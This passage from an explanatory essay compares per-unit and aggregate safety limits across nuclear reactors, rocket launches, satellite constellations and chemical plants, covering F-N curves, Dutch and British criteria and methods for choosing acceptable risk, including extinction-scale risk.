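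The number of damaged cores is only a rough guide to harm. A module with a tenth of a large reactor's power contains roughly a tenth of the radioactive material, so ten accidents at separate modules may release no more than one accident at a large reactor. A target for damage to public health should account for this, but a target meant to prevent a loss of public confidence perhaps should not, because ten small accidents could be worse for the industry than one large one. Modules that share a building or cooling system may also fail together, which makes their smaller size less protective.

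The advisory committee's 1980 proposal included limits per unit of energy. The committee compared nuclear power with coal, whose pollution it estimated would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which a 1,000-megawatt plant generates in about 14 months at full power. It proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths from nuclear accidents, and a goal of fewer than two, for the same amount of electricity. The Atomic Industrial Forum proposed a limit of 0.1 deaths a year per 1,000 megawatts of capacity, or 10 deaths a year for 100,000 megawatts, however many reactors produced the power.

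These limits fit the Commission's goal that nuclear power should be no more dangerous to society than its competitors, since people need a given amount of electricity and choose which source supplies it. But the limits still let the total risk from nuclear power grow as more of it is used. Total deaths from generating electricity might still fall if nuclear plants replaced coal plants, but not if they only met additional demand.

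### What the 2026 rule requires

In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a new set of licensing rules intended for advanced reactors. Part 53 applies to any reactor technology, while the older rules developed around reactors cooled by ordinary water. Developers may apply under either. Part 53 has two main sets of safety criteria, which the NRC (2026) explains in its response to public comments.

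One set covers design-basis accidents, selected accidents that the plant's main safety systems must be able to handle. The reference dose for people outside the plant is 25 rem, roughly what an American receives from natural background radiation in eighty years. This target is conditional, so it does not depend on how often such accidents occur. One commenter objected that a dose without a frequency cannot establish a risk. Others thought 25 rem far too high for the public. The NRC replied that the figure is a tool for choosing safety features, not an acceptable dose, and that other requirements deal with frequency.

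The other set covers a wider range of accidents, including very unlikely ones. For these, a developer must propose at least one measure of the plant's overall risk, called a comprehensive risk metric, and a target for it. The developer must also set criteria for judging individual accidents or groups of them, and provide several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any single one.

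Part 53 accepts the 1986 health objectives as the overall measure but does not require them. NRC staff had included them in an earlier draft of the rule. Commenters pointed out that the Commission rejected including them in March 2024, before the NRC published its proposal for public comment that October. The published proposal let developers choose other measures, and the final rule does too.

One commenter wanted the NRC to include the health objectives in the rule to protect the public, and another wanted a number for acceptable risk. Several industry commenters wanted to replace the required risk measure with a looser duty to "evaluate residual risk". The NRC rejected all these changes. It said that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough, and that the rules as a whole would keep new plants about as safe as existing ones.

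Flexibility is technically justified because the fuel in a molten salt reactor may already be liquid, so "core damage" has no clear meaning and the usual figure cannot apply. But the health objectives can still apply, because they concern people rather than reactor parts. The NRC could have required those objectives for every design while letting developers choose the engineering figures.

The flexibility extends to what the target is stated per. One developer might propose a limit on serious releases per module and another the same number per plant, so plants with seemingly identical targets could have very different risks. Whether a new plant is "about as safe" as an old one also depends on whether the comparison is per module or per plant. Ten modules that are each as safe as one existing reactor would together have ten times as many expected accidents as that reactor, although each accident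 might be smaller.

The NRC can address this when it reviews an application or issues guidance, but the criteria apply to one plant at a time. They set no combined limit for all the plants that developers may build under the rule. The NRC is also preparing another rule to speed up the licensing of very small reactors, which companies hope to produce in factories.

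## Targets per launch and per re-entry for rockets and satellites

The FAA, which regulates commercial rockets as well as airliners, limits the danger to the public from each launch. American regulators apply a similar limit to each satellite that falls back to Earth. The satellite limit has become controversial because companies now plan constellations, which are fleets of thousands or tens of thousands of satellites that work together.

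### The limits for a launch

The FAA's rule, which appears in the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, sets two main limits for members of the public:

- The expected number of casualties must not exceed 1 in 10,000 (0.0001) per launch.
- The probability that any one person becomes a casualty must not exceed 1 in a million per launch.

A casualty is someone killed or seriously injured. Expected casualties are the average number of casualties per launch if the same launch were repeated many times. Both limits cover falling debris, toxic gases and distant blast waves. Workers at neighbouring launch sites have looser limits, and aircraft have a separate one.

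For a single way in which a rocket can fail, engineers calculate the debris risk as

expected casualties = probability of failure × casualty area × population density

The casualty area is the total area of ground on which falling fragments would hit a person, allowing for the size of both the person and the fragments. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), a report to Congress, treats a person as a circle about 0.7 metres across, so even a small fragment has a casualty area of about 0.36 square metres. A fragment counts if it lands with more than 15 joules of energy, about as much as a 1.5-kilogram weight dropped from one metre.

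Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 50 chance of breaking up over a region of 100 square kilometres where 500 people live, and its debris has a casualty area of 1,000 square metres. The population density is 5 people per square kilometre, or 0.000005 per square metre. The expected number of casualties is 1/50 × 1,000 × 0.000005 = 0.0001, which just meets the collective limit. If the debris is equally likely to land anywhere in the region, each resident's risk is 1 in 5 million. A full calculation adds up the results for every type of failure and every place the debris could fall.

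The two limits are equally strict when 100 people face the same risk, because 100 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/10,000. If fewer people are at risk, the individual limit is stricter. If a million people are at risk, the collective limit requires an average individual risk of no more than 1 in 10 billion.

A limit on expected casualties alone would let an operator fly over a crowded city if its rocket were reliable enough. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash that causes ten casualties also comes to 0.0001 expected casualties. The FAA therefore requires extra protection against severe accidents. An operator can use a system that ends the flight if the rocket goes off course, prove to the FAA that the rocket is reliable enough, or show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties, given that the failure happens. The crash in the example would cause 10,000 times as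 many casualties as this last limit allows.

None of these limits depends on how many rockets an operator launches. A hundred launches a year, all at the collective limit, would result in 0.01 expected casualties a year. Someone who lived near the launch site and faced the maximum individual risk each time would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a casualty that year. The FAA assesses public safety one launch at a time, although it considers the combined environmental effects of all launches under one licence. In 2016 the FAA gave launches and re-entries separate limits, so a mission that includes both is allowed twice the expected casualties of a launch alone.

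### One in 10,000 per satellite

The FAA's re-entry limits apply to vehicles designed to return substantially intact, which most satellites are not. Commercial satellites need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) because they use radio frequencies. The FCC requires a casualty risk of less than 1 in 10,000 for each satellite that will burn up in the atmosphere. The US government had adopted the same figure as a guideline in 2001.

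When a satellite re-enters without control, analysts leave the probability of failure out of the formula because the satellite is certain to come down. The operator cannot predict where between the northernmost and southernmost points of the orbit the debris will land, so analysts multiply the casualty area by the population density between those latitudes, averaged over land and ocean.

The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research group that did the calculations for the FAA's report, estimated a casualty area of about 3 square metres for an early satellite in Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation. Beneath one of Starlink's main orbits, the average population density in 2035 would be about 19 people per square kilometre, or 0.000019 per square metre. The expected number of casualties would be 3 × 0.000019, or about 1 in 17,000 per satellite, which meets the limit.

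A constellation can pose a substantial risk even if every satellite complies. The table assumes that operators replace each satellite after five years and that every re-entry is exactly at the limit.

| Satellites in the constellation | Re-entries per year | Expected casualties per year | Chance of at least one casualty in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
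| 50,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 63% |

The limit per satellite can also give operators an incentive to divide a large satellite into smaller ones. By Aerospace's method, a 1,000-kilogram satellite in the same orbit would have a casualty risk of about 1 in 5,000 and exceed the limit. Four 250-kilogram satellites would each have a risk of about 1 in 20,000 and meet it, although the total risk would be the same.

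### The projection for 2035

In December 2020 Congress asked the FAA to study the danger from satellite constellations. The Aerospace Corporation assumed that companies would complete 12 large constellations that they had applied to the FCC for by March 2021. These would have about 55,000 satellites in orbit in 2035, of which 9,800 would make uncontrolled re-entries that year. About 28,000 dangerous fragments would reach the ground.

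The satellites would be expected to cause about 0.6 casualties in 2035, or one every two years. The FAA treats the more precise figure of 0.61 as a 61 per cent chance of a casualty, but the Poisson formula gives about 46 per cent. Aerospace estimated 0.072 expected casualties in 2021 from about 125 re-entries of large objects. Those objects, many of them used rocket stages, posed on average nearly six times the risk allowed for one satellite. By 2035 the average satellite would meet the limit, but there would be so many satellites that their total risk would be about eight times the 2021 figure.

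The risk to any one person would still be only about 1 in 13 billion per year. The FAA's main text gives this figure for 2021, but Aerospace's table gives it for 2035. The FAA considers individual risk a better measure than collective risk because casualties from space debris are so rare. But individual risk is a poor measure when almost everyone on Earth is exposed, because an individual limit of 1 in a million per year would allow about 8,000 casualties a year among eight billion people.

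Aerospace also estimated a 0.0007 chance, or about 1 in 1,400, that debris would bring down an airliner in 2035. With an average of 120 people on board, this adds 0.084 expected casualties. The estimate is deliberately cautious because it assumes that any fragment of 300 grams or more would destroy an aircraft it hit.

If all the upper stages of the rockets that carry replacement satellites re-entered without control, they would cause another 0.17 expected casualties a year. Averaged over roughly 115 launches, the risk from each stage would be about 15 times the limit for a satellite. The FAA's limit per re-entry applies when an operator deliberately brings a stage down. In 2023 operators could still leave stages in orbit to fall by themselves, so the limit did not cover some of the most dangerous re-entries.

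### SpaceX's objections

Starlink accounted for more than 85 per cent of the projected risk. In a letter dated 9 October 2023, SpaceX called the claims about Starlink "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate", as ABC 17 News reported, and complained that Aerospace had not consulted it. The company demanded a retraction, according to AVweb's *SpaceX Denies Public At Risk From Starlink Debris*. It objected that the analysis relied on 23-year-old data from Iridium satellites, which were not designed to burn up completely. SpaceX says it designed Starlink satellites to do so.

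Aerospace had taken a NASA estimate that a 560-kilogram Iridium satellite has a casualty area of about 6 square metres, and scaled it by weight. This is a serious weakness, because designers can choose materials that melt easily, which makes weight a poor guide to how much reaches the ground.

SpaceX also pointed out that nobody had reported debris from the Starlink satellites that had already re-entered, which numbered 358 by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's count, according to SpaceNews. This is weaker evidence, because most surviving fragments would fall in the sea, and people had recovered debris from fewer than 90 re-entries of any kind since 1960. Injuries were also unlikely even by Aerospace's estimate, which implies only about 0.02 casualties from 358 re-entries.

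The FAA had acknowledged that if SpaceX was right, constellations would add little to the existing risk. Without Starlink, the projection for 2035 falls from about 0.6 to about 0.08 expected casualties. The FAA recommended finding out definitively whether any debris survives. The per-satellite limit gives regulators little reason to do so, because an early Starlink satellite complies whether its casualty risk is zero or 1 in 17,000. For the whole constellation, the difference is between no casualties and about one every two years.

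### Whether to limit the whole constellation

Since 2019, US government guidelines have recommended that programmes with 100 or more satellites limit their cumulative casualty risk, but they give no figure and do not specify whether to add up the risk over a year or over the constellation's whole life. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, recommends a limit of 1 in 10,000 per satellite and a yearly assessment of the whole system, but it sets no limit on the total.

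The FCC asked for views on a system-wide limit on casualty risk when it updated its debris rules in *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2020). Operators that had or planned large constellations preferred a limit per satellite, while other commenters preferred a cumulative one. By September 2023 the FCC had not adopted a cumulative limit. It reopened the discussion, including casualty risk, in May 2024, according to *FCC's Space Bureau Seeks to Refresh the Record on Orbital Debris Mitigation* (2024).

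Companies had the same disagreement over whether to limit the risk of collisions in orbit per satellite or across a whole system. The National Space Society, an advocacy group, argued that a system-wide limit would make a satellite's safety requirements depend on who operated it (Communications Daily, 2024). The satellite operator Telesat said such a limit would interfere unnecessarily with constellation design. Its competitor Eutelsat/OneWeb replied that a per-satellite limit doesn't account for the number of satellites.

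SpaceX did support one limit on whole constellations, a cap of 100 years on the total time a constellation's failed satellites could spend in orbit. Twenty failed satellites that each took five years to come down would reach the cap. Many other operators opposed it, according to Communications Daily's *FCC's Object-Years Cap, Aggregate Risk Approaches Lack Consensus* (2024).

The FCC adopted new satellite rules, called Part 100, on 22 July 2026 and asked for comments on further changes, according to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026). Under the FCC's earlier proposal, applicants could certify that they met its debris criteria, including an acceptable risk of human casualties, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Seeks Comments on Complete Overhaul of Satellite Space and Earth Station*. The FCC's draft of the final order, *Space Modernization for the 21st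 Century* (2026), says that applications that comply with the rules should be presumed acceptable so that staff can concentrate on exceptions. The draft's list of main changes does not include a casualty limit for whole constellations, and orbital debris is among the subjects for further comment.

Because operators certify compliance, it matters more what the casualty criterion applies to. If it applies to each satellite, an operator with 40,000 identical satellites can certify compliance as easily as one with four, and the FCC has no reason to add up the risk across the satellites.

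A limit per satellite is simple to check, because an engineer needs to know only the satellite's design and orbit. It also treats equally dangerous satellites alike. But once a satellite passes, the limit gives its operator no reason to make it safer. Steering satellites into a remote part of the ocean would reduce the risk on the ground almost to zero, but it requires a reliable engine, fuel and precise control, which add weight and cost.

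A limit per constellation would give large operators a reason to accept that cost. If the limit were 0.01 expected casualties a year, an operator with 2,000 re-entries a year would have to reduce the risk per re-entry to 1 in 200,000, while an operator with 20 could have a risk of 1 in 2,000. The larger operator would need satellites 100 times safer, even if it served 100 times as many customers. The regulator would also have to keep the existing limit per satellite, or small operators could build more dangerous satellites than they do now.

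Operators could avoid the constellation limit by splitting their fleets. If the larger operator divided its satellites among ten companies, each company would have its own allowance, and the permitted total would rise to 0.1 casualties a year. The FCC could count companies with the same owner as one, but ten independent companies would still be allowed ten times as much risk as one. A yearly limit for the whole industry would prevent this, but the regulator would have to divide it among operators. The FAA asked whether the shares should be equal or assigned in order of application, and whether a satellite's risk should count in the year of launch or the year of re-entry, which can be hard to predict.

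The FAA said in 2023 that it could write a rule on the cumulative risk from constellations, but would not if the FCC began regulating that risk. An FAA rule would not cover satellites that foreign companies launch from abroad, so an operator could stay within an FAA limit by launching part of its constellation on those companies' rockets.

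## Limits on total harm and their division among installations

In the 1990s, Dutch engineers worked out how to divide a national limit on accidental deaths among individual chemical plants. Their method uses the F-N curve, a graph of societal risk that plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Regulators would need a similar method to divide a limit on falling satellites among satellite operators.

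### Reading an F-N curve

Suppose a fuel depot can have three kinds of accident. An engineer draws the depot's curve by adding up their frequencies, starting with the deadliest kind.

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency per year | Frequency of accidents at least this deadly (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas cloud reaches the town | 200 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Storage tank explodes | 20 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |
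| Fire in the loading bay | 2 | 0.001 | 0.00111 |

Each step along either axis of the graph is a factor of ten, so small and very large accidents both fit. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph. The depot passes if no part of its curve rises above the line.

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety specialist, proposed a line of this kind for reactors in 1967. Beattie (1975) describes it as a limit on the frequency of releases of radioactive material. Later criteria for chemical plants were based on deaths instead.

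### What the slope means

The usual formula for a limit line, given in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, is

F ≤ C / N^α

where C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α sets how steeply the line falls. On the graph, the line has a slope of −α.

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Engineers call such a line risk neutral, and Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that a single accident anywhere on it has the same product of frequency and deaths. With a slope of −2, the accident must be a hundred times rarer, and engineers call the line risk averse. The table compares two lines that both allow an accident killing 10 people once in 1,000 years.

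| Slope | Accident killing 10 | Accident killing 1,000 | Expected deaths per year from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| −2 | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 10 million per year | 0.01 and 0.0001 |

The steeper line in effect treats each death in the larger accident as 100 times as bad as each death in the smaller one. The usual justification is that the public minds 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 deaths in separate car crashes. A large accident can also overwhelm hospitals or destroy a community. But a steep line can lead a company to spend money preventing a very rare disaster when the same money would save more lives if spent preventing smaller accidents. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for British inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn, reported that researchers had questioned explicit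 aversion to large accidents. It told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead.

### The British and Dutch criteria

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 2001, treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency at one major industrial activity is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

The figure comes from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living there, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The criterion is therefore based on what one government accepted in one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

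The withdrawn guidance extended the British figure to accidents of other sizes by drawing a line with a slope of −1 through it, which gives F = 0.01/N. The Dutch line for a single installation, F = 0.001/N², starts lower and falls faster. The Danish EPA's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009), a review of European practice, reports some convergence on the Dutch figures, but the British criterion is far looser.

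| Deaths | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 per year | 1 in 2.5 million per year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in a billion per year |

The fuel depot would meet the British limit by a wide margin, but its tank explosion would be 44 times as frequent as the Dutch line allows, and its gas cloud 400 times as frequent. A site whose curve followed the British line up to 1,000 deaths would average 0.075 deaths a year, about 45 times as many as a site whose curve followed the Dutch line.

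Neither country has treated its criterion as a strict limit. HSE calls its figures guidelines, and according to the withdrawn guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a national network of safety experts, says the Dutch line was an "orienting value". Local authorities could approve a plant above the line if they gave reasons, and they had to justify the risk even when it was below the line.

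The Dutch government has since moved away from F-N curves, because a review found that they meant little to officials and residents. The Environment Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024, introduced "attention areas" around each hazard, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Authorities must still take account of the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, but the preferred method under the law is a qualitative judgement rather than a calculation. Some authorities still use the old F-N line. In South Holland, which includes the port of Rotterdam, Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024) calls for a calculation wherever a new development might plausibly exceed that line.

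### From a national limit to one installation

As with reactors and satellites, a limit for each site does not limit the national total. A Dutch committee that advised on flood defences therefore proposed starting with a limit for the whole country:

E + kσ ≤ 100β

E is the expected number of deaths per year from an activity, and σ, the standard deviation, measures how far the yearly number typically is from that average. The factor k, usually 3, sets the weight given to large accidents. The "policy factor" β is higher for activities that people choose and benefit from. The textbook gives 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving and 0.01 for living near a factory.

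The textbook compares two systems that have the same expected deaths, 0.01 a year, but different standard deviations. One has a 1 in 100 chance per year of killing one person, and the other a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. The standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. With k = 3, the totals are 0.31 and 3.01, so the system with the larger accident is about ten times worse under the formula.

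Vrijling, van Hengel and Houben showed in 1998 how to turn the national limit into a limit for one installation. Suppose there are M independent installations, and each has a small probability p per year of an accident that kills N people. The derivation has three steps:

- The expected number of deaths is E = MpN, and the standard deviation is approximately σ = N√(Mp).
- For rare, large accidents, E is much smaller than kσ, so the engineer can ignore it. The national limit becomes kN√(Mp) ≤ 100β.
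- Dividing by kN√M and squaring both sides gives p ≤ C/N², where C = [100β / (k√M)]².

The slope of −2 follows from using the standard deviation. For the Dutch line, the engineers set β = 0.03, k = 3 and M = 1,000, so that

C = [3 / (3 × 31.6)]² = 0.001

A check confirms the result. If each of the 1,000 installations is allowed one accident that kills 100 people every 10 million years, the country can expect one such accident every 10,000 years. Expected deaths are then 0.01 a year, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding three standard deviations to the expected deaths gives 3.01, slightly above the national limit of 3 because the derivation ignored expected deaths.

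If the number of installations grows tenfold, C must fall tenfold.

| Installations | C | Accident killing 100, per installation | Accident killing 100, nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 in a million per year | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 million per year | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million per year | 1 in 10,000 per year |

If the authorities instead kept C at 0.001 for 10,000 installations, they would permit ten times as many accidents of every size. E + kσ would rise to about 9.6, more than three times the national limit.

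The same method gives very different limits for different activities. The Netherlands has about 100 dike rings, areas that dikes and high ground protect from flooding. With β = 0.1, C is 0.11, which allows a flood that kills 1,000 people in one dike ring about 110 times as often as a chemical accident that kills 1,000 people at one plant. A separate limit on individual risk allows each dike ring to flood at most once in 10,000 years. The limit on societal risk is stricter than this if a flood would kill more than about 33 people.

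The formula matches the Dutch line for chemical plants when β is 0.03, but the textbook's own table gives factories a β of 0.01, which would make C nine times smaller. The engineers probably chose 0.03 to reproduce the existing line, which makes the match less impressive. β is a matter of judgement, and because the formula squares it, a modest change has a large effect on what a plant must achieve.

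The derivation also assumes that each installation can have only one size of accident. A real plant can have accidents of many sizes, and the Dutch line allows each of them. If the curves of all 1,000 plants followed the line from one death to 1,000, E + kσ would be about 12.6, four times the national limit.

Whether the plants fail independently matters even more. If a single cause, such as an error in control software that every plant uses, made all 1,000 fail together, the standard deviation would be 32 times as large for the same p, and C would have to fall from 0.001 to 0.000001.

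### Inconsistent verdicts

A plant can fail a limit-line test while a more dangerous one passes. Suppose plant A has only one possible accident, which would kill 50 people and is expected once in 4,000 years. It fails the British criterion, with 0.0125 expected deaths a year. Plant B's curve just touches the British line at 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. It passes, although it has 0.028 expected deaths a year and could kill 20 times as many people in one accident. The result depends only on the point where a curve comes closest to the line or crosses it, not on how much risk there is elsewhere.

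In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997), Evans and Verlander object that such lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions and are inconsistent, meaning that the verdict on a choice can depend on something irrelevant to it. For example, a company wants to add either a small or a large unit to a site. The small unit would have an accident killing 10 people five times in 10,000 years, and the large unit would have one killing 100 people once in 20,000 years. Either would add 0.005 expected deaths a year. Per 10,000 years, the British line allows ten accidents that kill 10 or more people, of which one may kill 100 or more.

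| Existing accidents at the site, per 10,000 years | Site with the small unit | Site with the large unit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 accidents that kill 10 | Fails: 12 accidents kill 10 or more | Passes: 7.5 kill 10 or more, 0.5 kill 100 or more |
| 0.7 accidents that kill 100 | Passes: 5.7 kill 10 or more, 0.7 kill 100 or more | Fails: 1.2 accidents kill 100 or more |

The company has to build the large unit at one site and the small unit at the other, although the danger each unit would add does not depend on the site.

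Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, or average harm. A regulator would give each size of accident a harm score, multiply it by the accident's frequency and add up the results. The score could rise faster than the number of deaths if society is especially averse to large accidents. Because the method adds the scores, the two units would rank in the same order at every site.

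The scores are difficult to choose. HSE notes that adding up different societal risks may require weights on which nobody agrees, such as how the death of a child compares with that of an elderly person. It concedes that the F-N method has drawbacks but considers it helpful "in the absence of much else". But choosing the slope of a limit line also requires a judgement about large accidents. The objection is strong against using a line as the only test of whether a plant may operate. It matters less if officials use the line to decide which plants to examine more closely and then compare expected harm.

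The national formula does not measure average harm either, and it can rate a likely accident as worse than a certain one with the same death toll. With k = 3, an even chance of killing 10 people gives a total of 20, while the certainty of killing them gives only 10, so a company could improve its score by making the accident certain. This flaw has little effect on accidents as rare as those at chemical plants, but it would matter if a regulator used the formula for common ones.

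### Splitting a site

A chemical company could split a site to pass the test, as satellite operators could split a fleet. Suppose a site has an accident that kills 50 people once in 3,000 years, which is more often than the British criterion allows. If the owner sold half the tanks to another company, each half might have such an accident once in 6,000 years. Both halves would pass, but the neighbours would be in the same danger as before.

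HSE counts all the chemical manufacturing and storage that one company controls in one location as a "single major industrial activity", so dividing the site on paper does not increase the allowance unless the ownership changes. It also counts a whole cross-country pipeline as one activity. The Dutch, by contrast, calculated the risk from pipelines and transport routes per kilometre, so a 100-kilometre pipeline had 100 allowances.

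HSE's definition still does not limit the combined risk from neighbouring sites run by separate companies. The risk that ministers accepted at Canvey Island came from several installations together, but the criterion derived from it applies to each company's site. Five neighbouring companies could each have an accident that kills 50 people once every 5,000 years on average, and the town beside them would then face one such accident every 1,000 years. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the total risk to each town from all the sites around it, but would then have to decide how to divide that limit among the companies.

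Splitting can also reduce the danger if the parts are far enough apart. Two small depots in different towns cannot kill as many people in one explosion as a large depot can. But the Dutch line relaxes the limit too much in return. A depot that could kill 100 people is allowed one accident in 10 million years. If the company replaces it with two depots that could each kill 50, each is allowed one accident in 2.5 million years. Together they are allowed eight times as many accidents and four times as many expected deaths as the original depot. With a slope of −1, the allowed number of expected deaths would only double.

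Recalculating C from the new number of installations would keep the national frequency of each size of accident constant. But companies would still have an incentive to split installations, because a company that splits one gets a second allowance while every other company's allowance shrinks slightly. Dividing the national limit among installations in proportion to their storage capacity would remove this incentive, as limits per unit of energy do for reactors.

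### Making room for new operators

A national limit also has to leave room for future plants. Suppose 1,000 plants share the Dutch limit and each runs at a C of 0.0005, half the permitted 0.001. If another 500 plants apply for permits, dividing the limit equally among all 1,500 would lower each plant's permitted C to 0.00067. These 1,000 plants would still meet that limit, but a plant that had used its full allowance would not, and it might need expensive changes even though it was no more dangerous than before.

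The regulator could instead let the newcomers use the share that existing plants have left unused. In this example, all 500 could then operate at the original limit of 0.001. But the careful operators would lose the chance to expand, and others would learn to claim their full allowance while they could. If existing plants kept the right to their unused share, there would be no room for newcomers, even though the actual risk was half the national limit.

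A regulator can hold part of the limit in reserve and issue permits that expire, so that every operator knows its share may change. Alternatively, it can let operators sell the share they don't use, which rewards them for being safer. Trading would need reliable estimates of each plant's risk, because an operator that underestimated its risk could sell allowance it was actually using. Trading could also concentrate the risk around one town unless each place kept its own limit. Companies that shared a limit on the risk from AI would face the same choices.

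Regulators often set stricter rules for new developments because building safely is cheaper than rebuilding. The Dutch limit on individual risk was 1 in 100,000 per year for small offices already standing near a hazard and 1 in a million per year for new ones. HSE similarly argues that refusing permission for new houses near a chemical plant costs little compared with altering a plant that already has neighbours.

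New housing can also tighten the limit on a plant. If a developer builds flats that raise the toll of the worst accident from 40 deaths to 80, the Dutch line cuts the permitted frequency of that accident to a quarter, although nothing at the plant has changed. HSE's advice on new housing depends mainly on individual risk. It advises against most developments where the risk is above 10 in a million per year, does not object on safety grounds where it is below 1 in a million, and considers the number of residents where the risk is between those levels. A series of developments where the risk is just below 1 in a million could therefore greatly increase the number of people one accident might kill, without HSE objecting to any of the developments.

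## How the acceptable level of risk is chosen

Someone has to decide how much risk to permit before regulators can divide it up. Whoever decides can compare the new risk with risks people already bear, set a ceiling and require companies to get as far below it as is reasonable, or weigh the cost of safety against the lives it would save. These methods often work well enough for a chemical plant, but they give very different results for a catastrophe that could kill everyone.

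### Comparison with familiar risks

The US Army and the NRC both set limits by comparison with other risks. The Army based its limits for nuclear accidents on natural disasters, and the NRC limited a reactor's risk to 0.1 per cent of other risks. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to make this method systematic. He argued that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its accidental deaths through trial, error and correction, so the record of past accidents shows what people will accept. For example, he counted about four deaths a year for every million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that figure to judge nuclear power. He also estimated that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those they don't.

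The main objection to Starr's method is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or have no power to change it. Deaths from coal smoke, for example, don't show that the victims thought the electricity was worth the risk. Starr recognised that authorities or dogma can influence what the public accepts. Researchers can survey people instead, but respondents can demand more safety without having to pay for it. Starr's defenders can reply that the historical record at least shows what people did when safety cost money. This is a good reply for risks that people understood and could avoid, such as skiing, but a poor one for air pollution.

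Comparing each technology's risk with existing risks also does not limit the total risk, because a thousand technologies that each added 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death would double it.

### The tolerability band

Britain's Health and Safety Executive normally rejects risks above its ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per year for a member of the public, whatever the benefits. It considers risks below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable and does not usually require further reductions. Between the two, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

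In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) cites a similar British rule for radioactive waste sites. The annual risk of serious health harm to the most exposed people must stay below 1 in 100,000, and the operator must keep looking for improvements until it falls below 1 in a million.

The weakness of the Executive's approach is the width of its band, whose upper limit is a hundred times the lower one. One town could face fifty times the risk of another because safety costs more at its plant, and both plants would comply. The company also knows its costs better than the inspector does and has a reason to exaggerate them. In the Executive's defence, a single figure would be too strict for some old plants and too lax for most new ones, while the duty to improve becomes more demanding as safety gets cheaper. The band itself rests partly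 on comparison, since the Executive set the public's ceiling at a tenth of the ceiling for workers and noted that it was close to the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

### Cost-benefit analysis

Economists put a price on safety with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American government agencies use values of about $10 million or more, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

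At the fuel depot from the F-N curve, a gas cloud could kill 200 people once in 100,000 years, or 0.002 expected deaths a year. A barrier that halves this risk for thirty years would prevent 0.03 expected deaths, worth $300,000 at $10 million per death prevented. The barrier passes a cost-benefit test if it costs less than that. Under ALARP the company might have to pay more, because it can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, not merely higher.

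The most serious objection is that the method adds up gains and losses without asking who gets them. A large enough profit for the depot's owner could outweigh the deaths of neighbours who gain nothing. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so the method could value a rich person's life above a poor person's. Economists reply that every safety budget implies a price for a life, and that stating the price stops one agency from spending a hundred times as much to save a life as another. Agencies can address the wealth problem by using the same value for everyone in the country. These are good reasons to use the method for choosing between safety measures, but they don't answer the objection about the neighbours, which is a reason to keep a ceiling on individual risk as well.

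### When everyone could die

Individual risk is a poor measure for a catastrophe that could kill everyone, as it is for falling satellites. A 1 in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. But if that were the yearly chance, each person's risk would be at the bottom of the British band, and an inspector who looked only at individual risk might ask for no improvement.

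Limits on large accidents are much stricter. Extending the British line for chemical plants, F = 0.01/N, to 8 billion deaths would give a limit of 1 in 800 billion per year. Nobody designed the line for accidents of that size, and the result depends on the same slope holding for accidents millions of times larger than any at a chemical plant.

If each life is valued at $10 million, eliminating a 1 in a million chance of extinction would be worth $80 billion. This calculation applies an American value to the whole world, including people who could not pay nearly that much. The value is also based on what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves while everyone else survives, so it may leave out much of what is bad about extinction.

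### Compton's three in a million

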